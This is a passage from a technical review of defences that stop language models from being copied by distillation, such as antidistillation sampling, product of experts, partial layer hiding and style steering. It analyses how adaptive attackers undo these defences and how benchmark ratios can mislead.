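$$\pi_{\text{rel}}^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda\, v(x,y)}$$

where π_ref is the undefended teacher. Antidistillation sampling approximates this rule, with an estimate of v that takes a lot of computation. Allouah and colleagues also try a cheaper estimate, which counts a reply as valuable if the teacher finds it much more probable than a small proxy student does. The rule then becomes a weighted product of the two models' probabilities, so they call the defence product of experts:

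$$\pi_{\text{rel}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\gamma}\, \pi_{\text{proxy}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}$$

In the lettuce problem, the teacher gave probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to "14", "16" and "48", and the untrained student gave them 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. If that student serves as the proxy and γ is 0.5, the defended teacher's probabilities are about 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15.

Each of these best responses treats the other side as fixed. A teacher that expects the student to reweight its replies should instead minimise the average over prompts of

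$$\log \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{rel}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, v(x,y)}$$

which depends heavily on the most useful replies, because the student will concentrate on them. Allouah and colleagues prove that an optimal pair of strategies exists, but neither of the defences they test solves this harder problem.

### Passive and adaptive students of the same teacher

The experiments used the same teacher, proxy and student models as Savani and colleagues. For each teacher, a passive student and an adaptive student trained on the same replies. The results are averages over three seeds. The adaptive student sent no extra queries, chose no prompts and rewrote nothing. "Time" is the time taken to generate the replies, relative to the undefended teacher.

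| Benchmark | Defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87.2% | 57.2% | 56.7% | 1.00 |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34.3% | 51.5% | 2.93 |
| GSM8K | Product of experts | 81.6% | 39.3% | 49.5% | 1.64 |
| MATH | None | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1.00 |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.85 |
| MATH | Product of experts | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.33 |

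On GSM8K, the distillation effectiveness (DE) of antidistillation sampling rises from 0.60 with a passive student to 0.91 with an adaptive one, and that of product of experts rises from 0.69 to 0.87. Antidistillation sampling lowers the teacher's accuracy by 5 points in both cases, but it lowers the passive student's accuracy by 23 points and the adaptive student's by only 5. Product of experts lowers the teacher's accuracy by nearly 6 points and the adaptive student's by 7.

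The ranking of the two defences also changes with the attacker. Antidistillation sampling is 5 points better than product of experts against the passive student and 2 points worse against the adaptive one, though the 2-point gap is within the variation between seeds. On MATH, the student gains 3.9 points by adapting to product of experts, but this could be chance because the passive student's score has a standard error of 2.9 points.

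Adapting made almost no difference to students of the undefended teacher, which suggests that it works by avoiding the damaged replies. The adaptive student does have slightly more data than the passive one, because it needs some held-out problems to judge which replies help. But this extra data is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two students, since it brought almost no gain when the teacher was undefended.

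The attacker's gain over the undistilled student is less clear, because two papers report very different baselines for the same model. The paper on conflict-aware adapters reports 43.5% on GSM8K before distillation, while Allouah and colleagues report 0.76%, perhaps because the model seldom gave its answers in the expected form. Against antidistillation sampling, the passive attacker's student got worse and the adaptive attacker's gained 8 points if the baseline is 43.5%, but both improved a great deal if it is 0.76%.

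A simple filter that discarded visibly broken replies helped much less than reweighting. In a separate run on GSM8K, the filter raised the passive student's score by 2.6 points under antidistillation sampling and 5.5 under product of experts. The adaptive students, without the filter, scored 15.7 and 12.7 points higher than the filtered passive students.

### The defender's own choices

A defence's strength has to be retuned whenever the proxy changes. Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family. At its old strength, antidistillation sampling cut the teacher's GSM8K accuracy to 21%, and the passive and adaptive students both scored about 1%. When the strength was roughly halved, the teacher's accuracy rose to 81.6%, the passive student scored 39.8% and the adaptive student scored 51.7%.

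With the smaller proxy, the passive score was about 5 points higher than with the larger one, while the adaptive score barely changed. Product of experts was still usable at the same strength, but the teacher fell to 78.0% and the adaptive student rose to 52.9%, so the smaller proxy made this defence worse for both the customer and the owner.

Product of experts damaged the teacher's reasoning less than antidistillation sampling did. A language model rated each trace from 1 to 5 on whether a reader could identify and check its steps, and more traces from product of experts received high ratings on both benchmarks. A person also rated 30 of the traces without knowing their source, and these ratings differed from the model's by 0.4 points on average.

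Allouah and colleagues also examined the rewritten traces that Ma and colleagues had published for GSM8K. The rewriting had cut the median length from 240 words to 2, and 72% of the rewritten traces had five words or fewer. If these are the traces behind the published scores, much of that defence's effect may come from removing the reasoning, which the customer would lose too. Ma and colleagues' student scored only a few points higher than one trained on final answers alone. Reweighting probably wouldn't help an attacker much here, because few of the replies contain any reasoning to favour.

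### Queries, prompts and the interface

Libon and colleagues vary how the attacker may query the teacher. By their account, the published tests of antidistillation sampling, DOGe, trace rewriting and the defences in *DistillGuard* all assume an attacker who submits each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back. The number of queries then equals the number of prompts. However, good prompts are hard to write in large numbers, while resending an old one adds only the provider's fee and some risk of detection.

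They tested antidistillation sampling with the original models and 5,231 GSM8K prompts, at five strengths that kept the teacher's accuracy at 70% or higher. In the original evaluation, when the teacher's accuracy fell 20%, the student's fell about 40%. The table shows the results as they strengthened the attacker.

| Attacker | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One query per prompt, replies used as they come | Falls by up to about 40% |
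| One query per prompt, with basic cleaning of the replies | Recovers much of the loss |
| Cleaning and at least twice as many queries as prompts | Recovers almost fully at the three weakest strengths |
| The same, with control over how a reply begins | Recovers almost fully at all five strengths, at the larger query budgets |

The same defence thus went from seeming effective to seeming nearly useless when the attack changed. Under the original attack, students of the more strongly defended teachers did worse than the undistilled student, but with cleaning alone, students did better than it at every defence strength.

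This cleaning helped more than Allouah and colleagues' filter did, perhaps partly because Libon and colleagues removed only the damaged passages, while the filter threw away whole replies.

Extra queries help the attacker because antidistillation sampling picks tokens at random. A second reply to the same prompt may avoid the errors in the first, and the attacker can keep the better one. But when the number of queries was fixed, repeating some prompts and skipping others made little difference.

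The last row shows the effect of prefill, an interface feature some providers offer that lets a caller write the beginning of the model's reply. Prefill added about 5 points at every query budget, because a teacher that starts from an ordinary opening produces less noisy text afterwards. A test of antidistillation sampling without prefill is therefore weak evidence of how well the method protects a service that offers it.

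### A budget based on an honest user

The choice of query budget can look arbitrary, since a critic can defeat many defences by assuming a large enough one. Libon and colleagues propose a "matched-utility budget", which allows the attacker as many queries as an honest user would need. If the defended teacher solves problem i with probability p_i on each attempt, a user who keeps asking until the answer is right needs 1/p_i attempts on average. For D prompts, the budget is

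$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{1}{p_i}$$

If every p_i is 0.7, the query budget for the 5,231 prompts is about 7,470. If p_i is 0.9 for half the problems and 0.5 for the other half, the average accuracy is still 70%, but the budget rises to about 8,140 because the hard problems take more attempts. Problems that the teacher never solves would make the sum infinite, so Libon and colleagues leave out any that it did not solve within 16 attempts, which were fewer than a tenth of the problems.

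The budget grows with the harm the defence does to users. At the stronger settings, the budget was large enough for the student to recover almost completely. These scores were estimated from the runs at fixed budgets, without training new students. With an undefended teacher, similar repetition had a negligible effect, so the gain came from undoing the defence.

The argument depends on both the honest user and the attacker being able to recognise a wrong answer. GSM8K has an answer key, and the attacker in the experiment repeated a prompt only when the answer was wrong. Someone asking a new question usually has no key, so an honest user may accept a wrong answer and an attacker may train on it. The assumption is reasonable for code with tests or mathematics with known answers. For open-ended writing, the attacker would need another way to judge replies, and the budget is harder to define.

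### Ten times as much data

Huang and colleagues attacked partly secured versions of Llama2-7B with larger datasets, of up to 500,000 examples, and measured the average distillation ratio (ADR).

| Attack set | First layer secured | Last layer secured |
|---|---|---|
| 51,000 | 25.3% | 86.5% |
| 100,000 | 25.3% | 89.1% |
| 200,000 | 25.2% | 91.3% |
| 300,000 | 25.5% | 94.5% |
| 500,000 | 25.8% | 96.9% |

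When only the last layer was missing, more data made the copy nearly complete. With the first layer missing, ten times as much data raised the student's average score by only half a point. About two thirds of that gain came from MMLU, where the student's score rose from 24.3% to 26.4%. This rise may not reflect learning, since a student that always picks the same letter can score a point or two above or below 25%. The student still solved no arithmetic or programming problems, although the largest training set included 20,000 examples of mathematics instruction.

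This is good evidence that collecting more examples will not make this attack succeed, but it is weaker evidence about other attacks. The scaling runs used FT-all, which trains the whole copy. Under SEM, the student only has to learn the secured layer's behaviour, so extra data might help it more. The composition of the sets also changed as they grew, so the table does not isolate the effect of size.

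Half a million examples is also very little data for training a network from scratch. At up to 512 tokens each, they contain at most 256 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 2 on about two trillion, nearly 8,000 times as many.

### Starting from a capable model

The starting point matters most for the fully secured baseline, where every layer of the student starts with random weights. A real attacker could start from a downloaded open model instead.

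The appendix to Huang and colleagues' paper happens to contain the scores needed to see what difference this makes, because Llama2-7B took the same tests as Llama2-70B. Suppose an attacker wants to copy the 70B model and begins with the 7B one. Before a single query, the 7B model already has these ratios (several of its reading scores appear under the wrong labels in the appendix, and the average below corrects for this):

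| Benchmark | Llama2-70B | Llama2-7B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 80.69 | 76.66 | 95% |
| TriviaQA | 73.47 | 57.23 | 78% |
| MMLU | 63.09 | 45.83 | 73% |
| HumanEval | 25.00 | 10.90 | 44% |
| GSM8K | 53.15 | 20.24 | 38% |
| Average of all 17 rows | | | 82% |

Correcting for chance lowers the average only to 77%. The published ADR for the fully secured Llama2-70B is 22.8%, and even with only the last layer secured, the copy reached just 77.9%. The attacker would therefore do better to download the smaller model than to copy the protected one.

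This means that 22.8% is the wrong estimate of what an attacker could have, not that the defence failed. The attacker took nothing from the teacher, so the share of the gap closed is zero. The two models come from the same developer and family, so the 7B model may be an unusually close substitute. It is weak in arithmetic and programming, where an attacker would still have something to gain from the teacher.

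Open models could also help an attacker defeat partial protection, by supplying better replacements for the hidden layers than random weights. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *No Privacy Left Outside*, on models that their owners had adapted from public ones. They reviewed schemes that keep part of a network in protected hardware and attacked one representative of each of five types. Their attacker could use public pretrained models, but the number of queries it could send was less than 1% of the number of training examples.

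Copies of partially protected models were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies of a fully hidden model. Copies of an unprotected model were 4.24 times as accurate, so the partial schemes removed only about a tenth of the accuracy available to the attacker. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests and found a range of 3.85 to 4.56, against 4.57 with no protection.

One of the failed schemes, Serdab, hides the first four layers, which is close to the arrangement that worked well for Huang and colleagues. The earlier tests used mainly convolutional networks, which may explain some of the difference, but it probably also matters whether the protected model was adapted from a public one. When an owner adapts a public model, its early layers may change little, which would make the public version a good substitute for the hidden one. Huang and colleagues used Llama2-70B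 to represent a model with no public relative, so their results should not be extended to a vendor whose product is an adapted open model.

Language models have the same weakness if the owner disguises the exposed weights instead of hiding them. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues compared disguised weights with those of public pretrained models and recovered the private weights with over 98% accuracy. Their attack defeated every existing lightweight disguise they tested, and they proposed a stronger one that resists it.

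Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to divide the model before training it. The owner leaves a public model exposed, trains small additions on the private data, and hides all of the additions, so the exposed part gives the attacker nothing that was not already public. In their tests, this protected the model as well as hiding all of it, with about a tenth of the computation needed by other schemes that hide only part of the model. Li, Zhang and colleagues later applied the idea to language models.

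### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders reasonably reply that a defence can be worth having even if someone can beat it. An attacker who can read all the weights needs hardly any queries to make an accurate copy. Zhang and colleagues define the purpose of partial protection as leaving only attacks that take tens of thousands of queries and produce a less accurate copy.

On this view, the budget needed to reach a fixed ratio is a better measure than the ratio at a fixed budget. If an attacker needs C queries to reach a given level against the undefended teacher and C_D queries against the defended one, the defence has multiplied the number of queries needed by C_D/C. A multiplier of two is trivial for 5,000 arithmetic problems, but for a campaign of millions of queries it could mean a much larger bill and twice as much traffic for the provider to notice.

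But the defence also increases the time the provider spends on each correct answer. In Allouah and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, antidistillation sampling took 2.93 times as long to generate replies and got fewer of them right, so each correct answer took about 3.1 times as long. With product of experts, each correct answer took about 1.8 times as long. At a similar strength of antidistillation sampling, Libon and colleagues found that twice as many queries as prompts were nearly enough to undo the protection. The provider would then roughly triple its own generating time to double the attacker's number of calls. That could still be worthwhile if the provider applies the defence only to accounts it suspects.

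These figures leave out some of the attacker's work. Libon and colleagues count local computing as free, but the attacker still has to notice that the replies are damaged, work out how to clean them and check that the cleaning worked. A well-funded laboratory can do this easily, while a small group may give up or unknowingly train on bad data.

Libon and colleagues suggest judging an attacker's budget against the next-best alternative, such as training a comparable model from scratch. An attacker could also have cheaper options, such as using a free open model as it is, buying worked solutions from human experts, or distilling a less protected competitor. A breakable defence is still effective if it makes copying the protected model cost more than these alternatives, and a weaker defence will be enough as open models improve.

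## Can ratios be compared across domains?

With only the last layer of Llama2-70B hidden, the attacker's student reached 99.3% of the teacher's score on PIQA and 40.1% on Natural Questions. Huang and colleagues measured both ratios on the same student, so the gap comes from the tests and from what the student learned from the attack. The table gives the remaining results, along with those for Mistral-7B.

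| Benchmark | Answer | Llama2-70B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | choice | 99.3% | 92.2% |
| Winogrande | choice | 98.3% | 89.5% |
| ARC-easy | choice | 98.5% | 86.6% |
| ARC-challenge | choice | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| HellaSwag | choice | 98.1% | 84.6% |
| BoolQ | choice | 100% | 97.3% |
| OpenBookQA | choice | 99.6% | 84.0% |
| MMLU | choice | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| BBH | written | 93.3% | 63.3% |
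| LAMBADA | written | 88.6% | 67.9% |
| GSM8K | written | 79.6% | 31.1% |
| TriviaQA | written | 72.3% | 38.7% |
| MBPP and HumanEval | written | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| SQuADv2 | written | 55.3% | 50.7% |
| Natural Questions | written | 40.1% | 31.8% |

For both teachers, every multiple-choice ratio is higher than every written-answer ratio. The Mistral-7B rows average 68%, so the paper's printed average distillation ratio (ADR) of 73.7% looks too high. After correction, the last-layer defence is still about 40 points weaker than full protection.

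### Scales that do not start at zero

Guessing raises the multiple-choice ratios, but it explains only part of the pattern. Mistral-7B's five commonsense ratios (the first five rows) average 87%. Correcting for chance lowers that average to 74%, still far above the 31% on GSM8K. For Llama2-70B, the correction lowers the same average only from 99% to 97%.

Tests marked by another language model have a similar floor. MT-Bench marks run from 1 to 10, so the lowest possible ratio against a teacher that scores 8 is 12.5%. A student that scores 4 has a ratio of 50%, but it has only three of the teacher's seven points above the minimum, or 43%. The practical floor is probably higher, because the judging model may rarely give fluent text the lowest mark. A tester can find this practical floor by having the same model mark an undistilled student.

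### Marking without partial credit

The ratio on SQuADv2 depends heavily on how software scores the answers. With the last two layers of Llama2-70B hidden, the same student answers give a ratio of 3% by exact match and 53% by F1. The main results list only the F1 ratio.

F1 combines precision, the share of the student's words that are in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that the student gave:

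$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the reference answer is "Marie Curie" and the student writes "Marie Curie discovered it". Precision is 2/4 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.67, while exact match is zero. The student of Llama2-70B may often have found the right phrase and then added words to it. If so, the 3% mostly reflects that the student no longer answers briefly.

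The same problem may affect Natural Questions, which also uses exact match. Its ratio was 40% with one layer hidden and 47% with two. Hiding more of the model should not help the attacker, so several points must come from something other than lost knowledge, such as answer format or luck in training.

Arithmetic problems are harder to score on for another reason. A model usually needs every step right to reach the correct answer. If the teacher gets each step right with probability p and the student with probability q, and errors at different steps are independent, the ratio for a problem of k steps is

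$$R = \left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{k}$$

With p at 98% and q at 93%, the student has lost about 5% of the teacher's ability at each step. The effect on the ratio depends on the length of the problem:

| Steps | Teacher | Student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 96% | 86% | 90% |
| 4 | 92% | 75% | 81% |
| 8 | 85% | 56% | 66% |
| 16 | 72% | 31% | 43% |

GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps. If four is typical, Mistral-7B's arithmetic ratio of 31.1% corresponds to keeping about 75% of the teacher's accuracy at each step, close to its chance-corrected commonsense ratio of 74%. For Llama2-70B, the per-step figure is 94% and the commonsense ratio is 97%. Much of the gap between commonsense and arithmetic ratios could therefore arise even if a student lost the same fraction of every skill.

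The close match is partly luck, because it depends on the assumed number of steps and because real errors are not independent. Assuming three steps for Mistral-7B gives 68%, and assuming five gives 79%. The GSM8K ratio also depends heavily on which layer is hidden. When Huang and colleagues hid the thirty-first of Mistral-7B's 32 layers instead of the last, the student still had 92% of the teacher's PIQA score, but it solved only 0.25% of the GSM8K problems, a ratio below 1%.

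### What the attacker practised

Half of the basic attack set comes from MMLU's auxiliary training questions and half from general instructions, with no dedicated collection of mathematics problems. The student model therefore had more relevant training data for MMLU, where the ratio is 97%, than for GSM8K, where it is 80%. An attacker who wanted to copy arithmetic ability would have chosen different prompts.

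*JudgeStealer* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be with a different kind of skill, judging other models' answers, which developers use to evaluate and train models. The attacker had 600 queries to copy this skill from the teacher, GPT-5.4, to the student, Qwen3-1.7B. The teacher could mark one answer from 1 to 10, pick the better of two, or rank three.

The attack requests only marks. If the teacher gives three answers 8, 6 and 3, the attacker can infer how each pair compares and how all three rank without asking again. This works because the judges' marks, comparisons and rankings agree about 89% to 95% of the time. The attack also picks answers on which the student is uncertain or seems biased. During training, it treats a mark close to the teacher's as partly right.

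Sun and colleagues compared this attack with three simpler ones that each used all 600 queries on one type of judgement. Each score is the percentage of judgements on which the student agreed with the teacher.

| Training data | Same mark | Better of two | Ranking of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks only | 32.5% | 17.1% | 23.5% |
| Comparisons only | 2.5% | 83.2% | 37.4% |
| Rankings only | 12.3% | 63.7% | 69.6% |
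| Marks, with inferred comparisons and rankings | 38.3% | 77.1% | 63.4% |

With the same teacher, student and number of queries, agreement on comparisons ranges from 17% to 83% depending on the attack. The student trained only on marks did worse than guessing among the three permitted replies (first, second or tie), so it had probably not learned to reply in the required form. A tester who ran only that attack could conclude that comparative judgement is very hard to copy.

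The last row also depends on the marking rule. The student matched the teacher's exact mark 38% of the time but came within one point 59% of the time. Since the teacher always agrees with itself, all of these percentages can serve as ratios, and the same student has copied 38%, 59%, 63% or 77% of the teacher's judging ability, depending on which is used. Subtracting the results of random guessing leaves about 31%, 42%, 60% and 66%, so chance does not explain the spread.

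A defence that works in one domain may also do little in another. Li and colleagues' DOGe, which retrains the teacher's last layer, cut students' scores by 9 to 39 points on mathematics and question answering. When Sun and colleagues applied this kind of defence to a judge, none of the student's agreement scores fell by more than 1.5 points. The judge replies with a single number, so the defence has almost no reasoning to disturb, but it may also have been set too weakly.

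### Hard tasks can look protected

A low ratio may mean that the task is hard for the student. In Allouah and colleagues' experiments, the same teacher and student had a ratio of 66% on GSM8K and 25% on MATH without a defence. The teacher's MATH solutions were just as open to copying, but the student, with 3 billion parameters, could not learn much from them.

This difference also appears in defended models. The figures below are for product of experts, which needs less compute than the other defence in those experiments, against the adaptive student.

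| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation ratio without a defence | 66% | 25% |
| Distillation ratio with the defence | 57% | 21% |
| Distillation effectiveness (DE) | 0.87 | 0.85 |

From the ratios alone, MATH looks almost three times as well protected. DE divides by the undefended student's score in the same domain, which removes most of the effect of difficulty, and by this measure the defence had about equally little effect on both tests. DE is therefore the better starting point for comparing domains. The two measures coincide when the defence consists of hiding some of the model's layers from attackers. Without that defence, an attacker can read every weight and so has a perfect copy, which makes the undefended ratio 100% in every domain.

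DE still inherits each test's chance floor and marking rule.

### One defence on three benchmarks

A defence that alters the teacher's logits shows how these problems combine. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, consider an attacker who can see the teacher's full probabilities. They aim to remove whatever the logits reveal beyond the correct next token. Writing X for the text so far, Y for the correct token and Z for the logits, they measure this as

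$$I(X;Z \mid Y) = I(X;Z) - I(Z;Y)$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the lettuce problem, the extra information includes the fact that "16" is a likelier mistake than "48". If the logits revealed only that "14" is correct, the measure would be zero and the attacker would gain nothing over training on an answer key.

Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a language model, so Fang and colleagues train a matrix that adjusts the logits towards two substitute goals. The adjusted logits should keep the correct token probable, and they should move a stand-in student's weights in a different direction from the original logits. They measure the second goal by the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The cosine starts at 1 and settles near −0.2 during training, so the adjusted logits end up moving the weights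 slightly against the original direction.

The attacker in the experiments trains on correct answers and the teacher's logits together, so a student trained on correct answers alone is the natural baseline. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B with the standard distillation method and a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family:

| Benchmark | Correct answers only | With undefended logits | With defended logits | DE |
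|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 73.1% | 71.7% | 0.98 |
| MMLU | 59.9% | 60.5% | 58.9% | 0.97 |
| MATH | 49.4% | 50.8% | 44.0% | 0.87 |

With the defence in place, the student kept 3.3 of the 4.7 points that the teacher's logits had added on GSM8K. On MATH, it scored 5.4 points lower than if it had trained on the correct answers alone. The undefended logits had added only 1.4 points on MATH, so an attacker who noticed the damage and went back to training on the correct answers would lose 1.4 points instead of 6.8. The defence also lowered the teacher's own MATH score from 53.8% to 50.4%.

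Fang and colleagues tested four distillation methods on several students and report a stronger effect on GSM8K than on MMLU. They suggest that disturbances accumulate over a long solution, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only one decision. The compounding formula supports this idea, but the chance floor on MMLU could also explain the difference. Across the three Qwen students and four methods, DE averages 0.92 on GSM8K and 0.97 on MMLU. Subtracting 25 points for guessing from each MMLU score lowers the MMLU average to 0.93, which removes about two thirds of the gap.

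The correction reverses the order for the two Llama students. Their average DE is 0.88 on GSM8K, while on MMLU it is 0.93 before the correction and 0.76 after it. The 0.76 is imprecise because some of these students scored only a few points above chance. Even so, the results do not establish that the defence works better on arithmetic than on academic questions.

### Does mathematics become protected first?

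Huang and colleagues report a difference between domains that seems to come from the skills themselves. They hid larger and larger parts of Llama2-7B, starting with a few weight matrices in the first layer. Hiding about 1% of the parameters was enough to protect mathematics, while protecting commonsense reasoning required hiding about 3%, which is the whole first layer. They conclude that technical abilities are harder to distill.

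The raw scores can be used to test whether the chance floor explains this. Each entry is a share of the teacher's score, and the commonsense columns are averages over five benchmarks.

| Parameters hidden | GSM8K | TriviaQA | Commonsense | Commonsense, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 66% | 80% | 99% | 98% |
| 1% | 0% | 33% | 75% | 43% |
| 3% | 0% | 0% | 51% | −4% |

The floor explains why the uncorrected commonsense ratio stops at about 50%. It also accounts for 32 of the 75 points at the 1% level, but not the rest. At that level the student scored 67.7% on PIQA, nearly 18 points above chance on a test of about 1,800 questions. It had therefore kept some of its commonsense skill while losing all of its arithmetic.

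Compounding can explain most of the remaining difference. A student that kept 43% of the teacher's accuracy at each of four steps would have a GSM8K ratio of 3.4%. Llama2-7B solves only 20% of the problems, so that ratio would mean about nine correct answers out of 1,319. The student solved none, averaged over three seeds, so it may also have lost something else, perhaps the answer format.

TriviaQA is a useful check because guessing scores zero on it, yet each answer is a single fact. Its ratio at 1% is 33%, much closer to the corrected commonsense figure than to GSM8K's. The ratio for HumanEval, where one wrong line can break a program, fell to zero, as it did for arithmetic. This suggests that how many steps in a row a student must get right matters more than whether the subject is technical.

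A second series of runs locates the two thresholds more precisely. The attack recovered almost no arithmetic ability with 50 million parameters hidden (0.7% of the model), while accuracy on PIQA, a commonsense test, stayed at 67% with 160 million hidden (2.4%). Arithmetic was also lost before commonsense in Phi-2 and Phi-1.5, although commonsense in Phi-1.5 did not fall close to chance until 7% of the parameters were hidden. The order is therefore fairly robust for this attack. However, the attack set contained no dedicated mathematics, so an attacker with worked solutions might recover more arithmetic ability from a model with only 1% of its parameters hidden.

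### Choosing and weighting the benchmarks

An average over domains depends on how many tests of each kind the researchers happened to include. Reweighting the ratios in the main results gives the following averages. (The first row differs from the published ADR because the paper counts SQuADv2 and programming twice.)

| Weighting | Llama2-70B, last layer hidden | Llama2-70B, all layers hidden | Mistral-7B, last layer hidden |
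|---|---|---|---|
| Every row equally | 85% | 26% | 68% |
| Six groups of abilities equally | 79% | 16% | 57% |
| Multiple choice only | 99% | 48% | 87% |
| Written answers only | 70% | 0% | 46% |
| Programming and arithmetic only | 69% | 0% | 36% |

With Mistral-7B's last layer hidden, an attacker keeps either 87% or 36% of the teacher's score, depending on which tests are used. The comparison between defences varies less. For Llama2-70B, hiding everything beats hiding only the last layer by 50 to 70 points under all five weightings.

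Such changes can outweigh small differences in ADR. Suppose the researchers added one more two-option test, on which the teacher scores 80% and a guessing student scores 50%. The resulting ratio of 62.5% would raise the ADR of the fully secured Llama2-70B from 22.8% to 25.0%, even though the student had learned nothing more. That rise is twice the gap between the strongest and weakest of the three strong arrangements.

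Researchers should choose the weights based on what the owner wants to protect, and fix them before seeing the results. An owner who fears the spread of one dangerous ability needs the result for that ability alone, because an average can hide it. In *DistillGuard*, for example, the mean DE hid the difference between mathematics and programming.

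## Can ratios be compared across model sizes, or predicted without an attack?

Students that guess on MMLU score about 24%. This gives a distillation ratio of about 36.5% against Llama2-70B, which scores 63%, and 53.3% against Llama2-7B, which scores 46%. The ratio from guessing alone therefore rises as the teacher gets weaker.

The table gives average scores across all seventeen rows in the appendix to Huang and colleagues' paper, for each teacher and for the student distilled from its fully secured version.

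| Teacher | Teacher's average | Student's average | Student ÷ teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 60.6 | 15.8 | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.6 | 15.8 | 26% |
| Phi-2 | 59.0 | 15.1 | 26% |
| Llama2-7B | 51.4 | 16.2 | 31% |
| Phi-1.5 | 47.2 | 15.9 | 34% |
| OPT-350M | 25.0 | 15.3 | 61% |

All six students learned almost nothing, and their averages differ by about one point. OPT-350M looks the easiest to copy only because it has so little ability itself, scoring 26% on MMLU, which is barely above chance. The last column is a ratio of means, as are all the ratios below from hiding different layers or different numbers of parameters.

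The same thing happens when a vendor improves a model. If a teacher's MMLU score rises from 63% to 90%, a guesser's ratio falls from 40% to 28%, although the defence is no better.

Subtracting the fully secured baseline starts every model at zero, but the score of a perfect copy still varies by model. A perfect copy of Llama2-70B would score 74 points above its baseline, and a perfect copy of OPT-350M only 39. A fairer comparison divides the student's gain over the fully secured student by the teacher's lead over that same student.

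### Does a larger teacher resist copying better?

The results with only the last layer hidden are the best ones for checking whether teacher size has an effect, because these students score well above chance. The last column below weights the fifteen rows in the paper's main table equally, whereas the published average distillation ratio (ADR) counts reading and programming twice.

| Teacher | Layers hidden | Published ADR | Average of the listed rows |
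|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 1 of 80 | 77.9% | 85% |
| Llama2-7B | 1 of 32 | 86.5% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 of 32 | 73.7% | 68% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 1 of 32 | 88.9% | 92% |

Hiding the last layer fails for all four teachers, so the weakness isn't limited to small models. But the table doesn't show that resistance grows with size. The two 7B models differ by 13 points in the published figures and 22 in the recalculated ones, while the two Llama models, one ten times the size of the other, differ by only 9 and 5 points respectively.

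Even the gap between the Llama models may come from the attack. One layer of Llama2-70B has roughly 0.9 billion parameters, compared with 0.2 billion in Llama2-7B, and the attacker had the same 51,000 examples for both. The attacker also made only three passes over the data for the larger model, instead of five. More data raised the ratio for Llama2-7B to 96.9%, so it might raise the ratio for Llama2-70B too.

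The amount a vendor has to hide also doesn't follow model size in any simple way, and neither a fixed number of parameters nor a fixed percentage carries over from one model to another. In Mistral-7B, the student's ratio fell from 62% to 26% when the number of hidden parameters rose from 50 million to 100 million. In Llama2-7B, the ratio was still 55% with 160 million hidden, and fell to 29% with 200 million. Phi-2 is less than half the size of either model, but it needed between 50 and 100 million hidden, the same range as Mistral-7B.

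### Smaller students and changes of style

Student size has to be considered separately because the attacker chooses the student. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) report in *Antidistillation is Cheap* that their defence hurts smaller students more than larger ones.

The defence changes the style of the teacher's reasoning when the owner suspects an account. Ngo and Chattopadhyay had the teacher, Gemma-3-12B, solve 200 problems normally and then again in a chosen style. They averaged the difference between the two sets of internal activations at selected layers and scaled it to length 1. During generation, the software adds this direction v̂ to the activation x at each token:

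$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha\,\lVert x_t\rVert\,\hat{v}$$

The strength α was between 0.03 and 0.10, so each push was 3% to 10% of the activation's length. The researchers divided the training replies evenly among four styles: informal notes, a digression into an unrelated subject, a false start followed by a correction, and dense jargon.

The method takes little extra compute because it needs no proxy student. Preparing the directions took under five minutes. On 20 test problems, the steered teacher took 18% longer than the ordinary one, while antidistillation sampling took 3.6 times as long.

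On GSM8K, steering lowered accuracy by 9% to just over 11% for Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and by 6% to 7% for Qwen3-8B. (These appear to be percentage points.) On MATH-500, the two smaller students, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-4-mini, lost about 10% to 12%, Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.7% and Qwen3-8B again lost 6% to 7%.

On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell about as much as the 3B student's, and only Qwen3-8B's fell noticeably less. Qwen3-8B was also the strongest student, so its ability may explain its resistance better than its size does. On MATH-500, both 8B students lost less than the 3B student, but Llama-3.1-8B had less to lose because its score was already low.

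The paper's claim about smaller students comes from another experiment, which simulated an owner who detects only some of the attacker's queries. The researchers steered 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the training replies. With up to 50% steered, the students did about as well as with no defence. From 75% upwards they lost accuracy, and Phi-4-mini lost more than Qwen3-8B. These were the only two students tested, and they come from different model families, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of their other differences.

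Ma and colleagues saw the opposite pattern when they tested trace rewriting. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost more points on GSM8K than the larger Llama-3.2-3B because its score was higher to begin with.

The effect of each style also varied between students. The digressions cut Qwen2.5-3B's GSM8K accuracy by up to 32%, although the teacher was most accurate in that style. For Llama-3.1-8B, the informal notes did more harm than the false starts, the reverse of what happened to the other students.

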